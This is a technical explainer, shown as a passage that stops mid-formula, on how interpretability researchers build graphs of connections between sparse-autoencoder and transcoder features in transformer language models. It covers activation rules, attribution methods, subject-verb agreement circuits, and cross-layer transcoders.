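# Graphs of connections between features in neural networks: what they show and what they leave out

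## What are features, and what does a graph of their connections contain?

A connection graph is a partial description of how a neural network computes its output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that often match something a person can name, such as a Polish surname or a plural subject. Its edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have drawn such graphs for language models mostly since 2024. They hope to trace a model's answer back through the steps that produced it.

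The edges cover only part of the computation. Between one feature and the next, the network also applies thresholds, rescales vectors and computes which earlier words to draw information from. The usual methods hold some of these operations fixed and leave others out, so a graph's usefulness depends on how much those operations matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token that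 could come next.

Some of these steps are linear, meaning the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, possibly plus a constant. Linear steps are easy to explain because each input contributes separately and the contributions add up.

The residual stream is the vector at a token position to which every sublayer adds its output. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because the stream is linear, they could multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer to get "virtual weights" that connect the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them.

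An MLP sublayer multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. In the original transformer the nonlinear function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix and the sublayer would be linear.

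An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head first computes an attention pattern, which gives every position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it. To get these weights, the head takes the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each candidate position, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. Computing the pattern is nonlinear. The head then uses the weights to average the vectors at those positions, multiplies the average by fixed matrices and adds the result to the stream. This second step is linear if the pattern is held fixed.

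Normalization comes before each sublayer. It usually recentres the vector and divides it by a measure of its overall size. The divisor depends on every entry, so a large contribution from one source shrinks the effect of all the others. If the divisor is held fixed, normalization is linear. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, arguing that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale.

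### Why not single neurons?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a graph. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, spreads each feature over many neurons. It is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

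"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Its small example network had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

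Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the direction of each absent neighbour. Superposition therefore relies on some nonlinear filtering, such as a threshold anywhere between 0.31 and 1, to remove these false readings. If the features on both sides of an absent one are active together, its false reading rises to 0.62, so superposition works best when features are rarely active.

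Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, and that the methods described next can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Some researchers still prefer neurons as the units, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

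### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find feature directions. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, for example the residual stream after layer 20, and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In slightly simplified notation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

x = x̂ + ε

Each row of the encoder matrix E is the encoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature reads from. Multiplying that row by x and adding the feature's entry in b gives a score, the pre-activation. The activation rule σ turns these scores into strengths, most of which are zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature writes to. Both b and c are learned offsets. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and ε is the reconstruction error,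 the part of x that the features don't capture.

A feature is a learned direction together with a number for how strongly that direction is present on a given token. Some papers call a feature a latent.

Training usually minimizes the squared length of ε plus a penalty for using many features. These aims conflict because using fewer features normally makes the reconstruction worse. Large dictionaries ease the conflict. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as dimensions for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x.

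### Three activation rules

Three rules for σ recur in this literature. Suppose five features have the scores 2.0, 0.3, −0.5, 1.1 and 0.9.

| Rule | What happens to a score z | Resulting strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z stays if z > 0; otherwise it becomes 0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 0.9 |
| JumpReLU, threshold θ = 0.5 | z stays if z > θ; otherwise it becomes 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 1.1, 0.9 |
| TopK, k = 2 | z stays if it is among the k largest; otherwise it becomes 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 1.1, 0 |

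In practice, JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold for each feature. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to SAEs because an absent feature's score is low but not always negative. The 0.3 above may be interference, but ReLU lets it through. Training could lower every score by 0.5 through the offset b, but the strengths would then be 1.5, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.4, making the features that are present look weaker than they are. JumpReLU removes the small score and leaves the large ones unchanged. It is also discontinuous, so as a score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the strength jumps from 0 to 0.51.

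TopK fixes the number of active features directly, so Gao and colleagues needed no penalty term in training. Their code applies a ReLU afterwards to rule out negative strengths, though the k largest scores are almost always positive. Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. If the fifth score in the example rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the fourth feature switches off, although its score is still 1.1.

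### Transcoders

An SAE breaks down the activation vectors that go into and come out of a mechanism in the network, but it doesn't explain how the mechanism computes its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main limitations.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed the problem for MLP sublayers by keeping the encoder-decoder structure and changing the target. A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP sublayer and is trained to approximate the vector that leaves it, so training minimizes the squared length of MLP(x) − x̂ instead of the x − x̂ used for an SAE. A good transcoder can replace the MLP sublayer, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder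 (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing*. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Changing the target does not seem to make features harder to read. Dunefsky and colleagues randomly chose 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for the same layer of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and looked at the texts on which each was strongest, without knowing which network it came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, a difference too small to favor either network with samples of this size.

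Such labels are summaries that people write after training, and they can be imprecise. For one transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, the same researchers computed how much each token in the vocabulary would directly raise the feature's score. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and the researchers concluded that the feature responds to Polish surnames. This fits most of the list, but "-oglu" is a Turkish ending and "-chenko" is a Ukrainian one.

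### Nodes, edges and error nodes

A node in a connection graph usually stands for one feature at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens has three nodes. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also have nodes for the initial vectors of the prompt's tokens and for the output logits. An edge is an arrow from an earlier node to a later one that it affects. Its weight gives the size of the effect, and is positive if the earlier node raises the later one and negative if it lowers it.

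An error node represents the reconstruction error ε at a particular place in the network. Marks and colleagues include these errors in their graphs alongside the features, so that the two together add up to the model's actual activity. Sharkey and colleagues call error nodes an inadequate solution because they contain everything the features failed to capture but don't explain any of it. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches one.

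In one of their examples, an 18-layer model received the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". In the simplified graph, edges run from features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote the first letter of each word in the correct position. Those features lead to a "say DAG" feature and to the output. The full graph is much larger. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. After pruning, a typical graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

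### Three things called a graph

Researchers use the words "circuit" and "graph" for three different objects. They are easier to distinguish with a hypothetical example in which two features, A and B, both affect a third feature, C.

A bare list of connections contains only the arrows A → C and B → C. In the standard procedure that Sharkey and colleagues describe, circuit discovery picks out the nodes and edges that matter for a chosen task. Such a circuit need not include how strong the edges are or what C does with its inputs.

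A weighted graph for one prompt adds a number to each edge. If A has strength 2.0 on that prompt and B has strength 1.0, the edges from A and B to C might be +0.8 and −0.3, which gives C a score of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues compute attribution graphs of this kind by holding attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on the prompt. Marks and colleagues instead average the effects over a set of prompts, so their numbers describe the set as a whole.

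Dunefsky and colleagues explain that a graph for a single input does not show how its features interact on other inputs. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature on one sentence. The graph for that sentence does not show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active while the later one is not.

Prompt-independent weights and each node's activation rule provide more information. In the invented example, these would be virtual weights of 0.4 from A to C and −0.3 from B to C, and a threshold of 0.4 for C. Dunefsky and colleagues obtain such weights from the transcoders alone, without running the model on any text, and Ameisen and colleagues call theirs global weights. These weights describe the direct path through the residual stream, but normalization still rescales that path on every prompt, and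 the strength of any path through an attention head still depends on the attention pattern.

If a new prompt lowers A to 1.5 and changes nothing else, the score of C falls to 0.3 and C switches off. The bare list isn't enough to predict this, and the one-prompt graph gives at most the new score, without the threshold that determines whether C is active. A graph without activation rules can therefore support claims about what contributed to C on the prompts that someone has examined, but predicting when C will be active on other prompts also requires the rules.

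## How are connections between sparse autoencoder features measured?

The example with features A, B and C used invented weights. To get real ones, researchers change the strength of one feature, or calculate what such a change would do, and record the effect on the model's output or on the score of another feature later in the network. Marks and colleagues measure effects on the output.

### Putting the features inside the model

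Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M's initial token vectors and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model with 26 layers, they used a public set of SAEs with 16,384 features each. At each of these places, they replaced the activation vector x with its reconstruction x̂ plus the error ε. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets a researcher alter each feature and each error separately.

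Marks and colleagues treat the error ε as a constant when they compute a feature's effect, because recomputing it as x − x̂ after changing the feature would cancel the change. They measure the effect of each error node in the same way, although an error node stands for a whole vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, and a feature node stands for one number.

### The effect of a feature on the output

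The method needs an output measure m and usually a pair of prompts. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", m can be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is then

IE = m(first prompt, with a set to its value on the second prompt) − m(first prompt)

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers". The researcher runs the model on "The teacher", sets the feature to 3, recomputes everything downstream, and measures how far the metric m moves towards "are". If there is only one prompt, the researcher sets the feature to zero instead.

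This method requires a separate run of the model for each node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 425,984 features in total. Only features whose strength differs between the two prompts can have an effect, but that still leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 per example.

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using a derivative:

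IE ≈ (rate at which m changes with a, on the first prompt) × (change in a)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every node at once, using two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. The estimate is exact if m changes at a constant rate as a moves from one value to the other, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose m stays at 0 until the feature's strength passes 1, then rises by 1 for each further increase of 1. Raising the strength from 0 to 3 increases m by 2, but attribution patching estimates an effect of zero because the rate of change at the starting point is zero.

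Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the rate over several points along the way. Marks and colleagues use ten. In the example, with points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0, the rate is 0 at three points and 1 at seven. The average is 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true 2. This takes more computation, which grows with the number of points and the depth of the model.

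Marks and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were clearly more accurate there, so the researchers used them for their experiments.

### From nodes to edges

An edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d measures the part of u's effect on the output that goes directly to d. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

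edge weight ≈ (rate at which m changes with d) × (rate at which d changes with u) × (change in u)

If u rises by 2, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 0.3, the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The rate of 0.5 excludes any influence that passes through other nodes between u and d, which the calculation treats as constants. For example, a residual-stream feature in one layer can affect one in the next layer both directly and through the MLP. The route through the MLP has its own edges, so including it in the direct edge would count it twice.

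These edge weights are in units of the output measure, m. If feature u strongly influences feature d but d barely affects m, the edge from u to d is weak. Its weight can also change when the researcher studies a different output. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, an edge into a feature measures the effect on that feature itself.

Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose average effect over the dataset exceeds a node threshold in absolute value, then the edges that exceed an edge threshold. If all the prompts follow one template, a feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, they first sum each feature's effects over all positions, so it counts as one node. They chose the thresholds for their annotated circuits by hand to keep the number of nodes manageable, so the size of these circuits partly reflects convenience.

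### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

The main test was a grammatical task in which the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. There were four sentence types:

| Sentence type | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
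| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

To see how much of the behavior a circuit explains, Marks and colleagues kept its nodes and set every other node to its average value over the dataset. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

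A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every node set to its average. The test sentences were not used to find the circuit. The tests covered only the later two thirds of each circuit, because features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words.

About 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. In circuits built from neurons by the same method, it took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half of the performance.

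This comparison favors the features, because a single error node carries a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing those of the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. Part of the small circuits' performance therefore comes from activity that the SAEs fail to explain.

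The reverse test is less open to this objection. Removing only a few nodes of the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

People also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues report that human raters, scoring interpretability from 0 to 100, gave random neurons in Pythia-70M an average of 32.6 and random features 52.8. The features with the largest effects on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3.

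For that sentence type, the researchers interpreted one small circuit in each model by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. For example, "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "has". Some features detect that "girl" is singular and promote singular verbs in general. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model must predict the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural. In both models, the circuit shared over 85% of its features with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Each of the two circuits interpreted by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this account covers about a fifth of the measured performance.

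### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also applied their circuits in a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained classifiers on the internal activity of the two models to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels matched gender as well as profession, and a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

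In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. computed a circuit for each classifier, inspected every feature in it, and judged whether the feature was relevant to a person's profession. They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. One of the features they judged irrelevant was active on words about women and promoted words such as "husband". They set all the features judged irrelevant to zero, and in one variant they also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

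The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. For gender, 50 is ideal because it means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Accuracy on | Original classifier | Random features removed | SHIFT | SHIFT and retraining | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
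| Pythia: profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma: worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even when the researchers used the balanced labels to find the ones most responsible for detecting gender. Those neurons also carried information about profession, and removing them raised the Pythia classifier's profession accuracy only to 75.5% and lowered the Gemma classifier's to 65.1%.

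SHIFT is good evidence that the method finds features that matter and that people can judge them correctly. It provides no evidence about the connections, because the researchers chose which features to remove by looking at the texts on which each feature was active and the words it promoted, without using the circuit's edges.

### Why a connection depends on the input

The middle factor of the edge formula, the rate at which one feature changes another, does not involve the output measure. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes all such rates between the SAEs of two neighboring layers as a single matrix:

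W = E J D

D is the decoder matrix of the upstream SAE and E is the encoder matrix of the downstream SAE. J is the Jacobian of the transformer block between them, a table of how fast each number that leaves the block changes with each number that enters it. The product reads from right to left. One extra unit of upstream feature i adds its decoder vector dᵢ to the residual stream. Multiplying by J gives the resulting change after the block, and taking the dot product with the encoder vector eⱼ gives the change in the score of downstream feature j.

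E and D are the same on every input, but J is not. A block adds the outputs of its sublayers to the stream, so J is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of those sublayers. The identity part gives each pair of features a constant connection, eⱼ · dᵢ, through the stream itself. The rest varies. For an MLP sublayer, the connection is a sum over neurons of

(effect of feature i on the neuron) × (slope of the neuron) × (effect of the neuron on feature j)

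The first and last factors are constants that come from the weights. The slope depends on the neuron's current input. For a ReLU neuron, it is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For example, if two neurons link feature i to feature j and their constant factors multiply to 0.6 and −0.5, the connection is 0.1 when both neurons are on, 0.6 when only the first is on, and −0.5 when only the second is on. So the same two features can have a positive connection on one token and a negative one on the next, depending on which other features are active. Normalization and attention make J vary further.

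Even on a single input, W gives only the rates of change at one point. Li found that these rates can be poor predictors of a larger change's effect when that change alters which features are active.

### Training for fewer connections

Ordinary SAE training does not encourage features to have few connections. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that separately trained SAEs may represent something as one feature in one layer and as several narrower features in the next. Any extra connections that result come from the SAE training rather than from the model.

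Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP sublayer and one on its output. To the two reconstruction errors they added a penalty on the connections:

loss = error of the input SAE + error of the output SAE + (λ/k²) × Σ|Wⱼᵢ|

The number λ sets how much weight the connections get in the training loss. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each have around a billion possible connections per token, too many to compute during training. But both SAEs use the TopK rule with k = 32, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections can be nonzero on a given token. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these with three matrix multiplications, and training a pair of SAEs this way took about as long as training two ordinary ones.

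In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, SAEs trained with the penalty had far fewer large connections than ordinary SAEs. At a moderate λ, they preserved the model's performance almost as well, and an automatic test rated their features about equally interpretable. The researchers compared measures of overall size that give more or less weight to the largest connections, and found that most of the change came from concentration in fewer connections rather than from every connection shrinking. When they repeated the training on a model with random weights, the connections were much less sparse and the penalty helped less, so the sparsity at least partly reflects something the model learned.

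The penalty acts on rates of change at one point, and a connection with a rate near zero could still matter for larger changes. Farnik and colleagues therefore varied the strength of one input feature over its normal range, held the other features fixed, and recorded the strength of one output feature as a function of the input. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were straight lines and 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat up to a threshold and straight beyond it. In a larger sample of 10 million pairs, they lowered the input feature by 1, a large change given its median strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the rate predicted the size of the effect almost exactly. In most of the other pairs, the rate was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, typically because it crossed a threshold.

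The test holds all the other features fixed, so a straight line on one token does not imply the same slope on the next. Farnik and colleagues also recorded how much each connection varied from one occurrence to another. In Pythia-410M, the median standard deviation was about 38% of the median size of a connection, and in two smaller Pythia models it was about 25%. These figures are rough because the typical pair of features occurred together only a few times in the sample, but they suggest that connections vary moderately even between features trained to have few connections.

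Jacobian SAEs have so far worked for one MLP sublayer at a time. In the only independent test cited here, Fillingham and colleagues ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, removed more and more of them, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a toy model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs improved the total score by a modest 8.54% over ordinary TopK SAEs. They did better than TopK SAEs in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last, and the researchers could not train them effectively across whole transformer blocks.

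### Making the connections constant

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already tried to remove the dependence on the input. They replaced each MLP sublayer of GPT-2 small with a transcoder and used SAEs for the initial token vectors and the attention outputs. An upstream feature then reaches a transcoder feature without passing through any MLP neurons, so J drops out of the product. The connection is eⱼ · dᵢ on every input, which Ge and colleagues call "edge invariance".

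A transcoder contains a ReLU too, so it may seem that the problem has only moved. The difference is where the ReLU sits. In the original model, thousands of neurons lie between one feature and the next, and their slopes change the edge. In a transcoder the ReLU belongs to the feature itself. If kᵢⱼ is the constant connection from feature i to feature j, the strength of feature j is

fⱼ = ReLU(k₁ⱼf₁ + k₂ⱼf₂ + …)

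The edges stay the same, and the nonlinear step happens inside a node that the researcher can see and label.

Measuring connections through attention takes two steps. With the attention pattern held fixed, an edge through a head equals a constant times the attention weight. Ge and colleagues then explain the weight itself. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Each pair contributes the product of the two features' strengths and a constant. For example, in a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice, GPT-2 small predicts "M" after the second "Web" by attending to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most to this score combined a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M".

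Ge and colleagues find the important part of a graph by scoring each node. The score is the node's strength multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that strength. The usual procedure computes all the scores and then deletes the low-scoring nodes, which may already have contributed to the scores of earlier nodes. Hierarchical Attribution, their method, stops the backward calculation at a node as soon as its score falls below the threshold. On 20 prompts, it consistently preserved more of the output than the usual procedure with the same number of nodes. They also proved that the scores of a graph's starting nodes add up to the strength of the node it explains, so a researcher can see, without running any interventions, how much a smaller graph accounts for.

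The graphs still depend on the input through the ReLU in each node and the attention patterns. Ge and colleagues expect that a feature's main contributor will usually activate it again on other inputs, unless new features with negative edges appear, but this was an untested intuition. In one of their own examples, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same if the first two names are swapped. Earlier work had treated the two prompts as one task, and both involve the same attention heads, but Ge and colleagues found that the features involved were entirely different. When "Mary" follows "and", the model appears to retrieve it as the second of two linked names, and when it comes first, as the main topic of the text.

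## How do transcoders make the connections linear?

Without transcoders, the connection between two features passes through MLP neurons, which make it vary from one input to the next. Transcoders take those neurons out of the path, so the connection stays constant. Other researchers had suggested training a sparse network to imitate an MLP sublayer, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore the idea in detail and to trace circuits with it. Ge and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. Ameisen and colleagues then built transcoders into a procedure for drawing an attribution graph of a single prompt, and several other groups now use that procedure.

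### Removing the MLP from the path

Once a transcoder replaces each MLP sublayer, the direct connection from an earlier feature i to a later feature j is the dot product of i's decoder vector with j's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply this constant by the strength of feature i to get its contribution on a given input:

contribution of i to j = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the strength fᵢ depends on the input, so the formula gives both a general connection and its importance on one input. An average of measured effects over many inputs, by contrast, does not describe any one of them. The formula leaves out the constant offset in feature j's score and assumes that feature j is active, so that its ReLU passes the score on unchanged. It also leaves out routes through features in intermediate layers, which have their own edges.

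This is useful only if transcoders imitate MLP sublayers well. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, put each into its model, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. The comparison may favor transcoders somewhat, because they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

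They also tested whether they could work out what a feature does from the two factors alone. They picked a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small without looking at any text that activates it. On one input, they found strong contributions from features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, and an opening parenthesis a few tokens earlier. Another contributing feature's strongest constant connections came from features for Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons between citations in parentheses, and confirmed this by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

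### Cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector for each feature and writes only to the output of its own MLP sublayer. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream that enters layer l's MLP sublayer and y(l) is the vector that leaves it, then

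f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

E(l) is the encoder matrix of layer l, and f(l) holds the strengths of that layer's features. D(2→l) contains the decoder vectors through which layer 2's features write to layer l. The reconstruction ŷ(l) therefore depends on the features of layer l and all earlier layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design with learned offsets in the encoder and decoder.

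Training adjusts all layers together to minimize

Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × fᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and measures reconstruction error. The second runs over all features and penalizes their activity. λ and c control the size and shape of the penalty, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Without this length in the penalty, training could lower the penalty while keeping the output the same, by halving every feature's strength and doubling every decoder vector.

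The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1. Increasing the product inside it from 0 to 2 raises the penalty to 0.96, but increasing it from 2 to 4 adds less than 0.04. A strong feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderate one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Dunefsky and colleagues used the sum of the strengths as their penalty, so a feature twice as strong added twice as much.

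Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%.

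The main advantage of a CLT is that it produces shorter graphs. In many models, several layers in a row strengthen the same information. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each of those layers, while a single CLT feature can write to all of them. With 10 million features in each case, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The original network may still perform the steps that a CLT feature skips.

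A CLT also needs many more decoder vectors than per-layer transcoders do. For a 16-layer model, a CLT has 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, in 136 GPU-hours (17 hours on eight H100s). Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several AI organizations report that in tests on GPT-2, CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. JumpReLU was the best activation function for CLTs, but ReLU and TopK were also reasonable.

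### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and leaving attention and normalization running as usual. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors build up. On test prompts that the original 18-layer model had completed correctly but without great confidence, the best replacement model chose the same next token about half the time.

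To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model so that it matches the original on that prompt. They run the original network once and record the output of every MLP sublayer. At each layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the recorded output and add the difference back as a constant. If the MLP sublayer's output along some direction is 3.0 and the transcoder's is 2.7, the constant is 0.3 along that direction. These constants become the error nodes of the graph.

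They then freeze the attention patterns. If a head gave an earlier token a weight of 0.8 on this prompt, the weight stays at 0.8 even if the features change.

Finally, they freeze the normalization denominators, the numbers by which normalization divides each vector. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT* that recentring a vector by subtracting its mean is already linear, so only the division needs freezing.

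The result is the local replacement model, which reproduces every activation and output of the original network on this prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls it "local" because the error terms and attention patterns differ from one prompt to the next. The only nonlinear operations left are the features' activation rules.

### The edge formula

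In the local replacement model, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source on this prompt. The factor w(s→t), here called the path weight, is the amount by which one extra unit of the source would raise the target's pre-activation along direct paths. A direct path starts at one of the source's decoder vectors and ends at the target's encoder vector, and passes only through the residual stream and frozen attention heads. In the two-layer example of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a feature in the first layer can reach an output logit through the stream alone or through an attention head in the second layer as well. The path weight adds up all such routes.

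Suppose the source is at an earlier token than the target, so its effect can reach the target only through attention. One head gives the earlier token a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After passing through either head's fixed matrices, the source's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector. If all normalization denominators equal 1, the path weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

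Unlike a virtual weight, which covers only the route through the residual stream, the path weight changes with the attention pattern.

Each token or error node stands for a whole vector and has no single strength, so that vector replaces the strength and the decoder vectors in the formula.

All the steps between the nodes are now linear, so the pre-activation h(t) of a target feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

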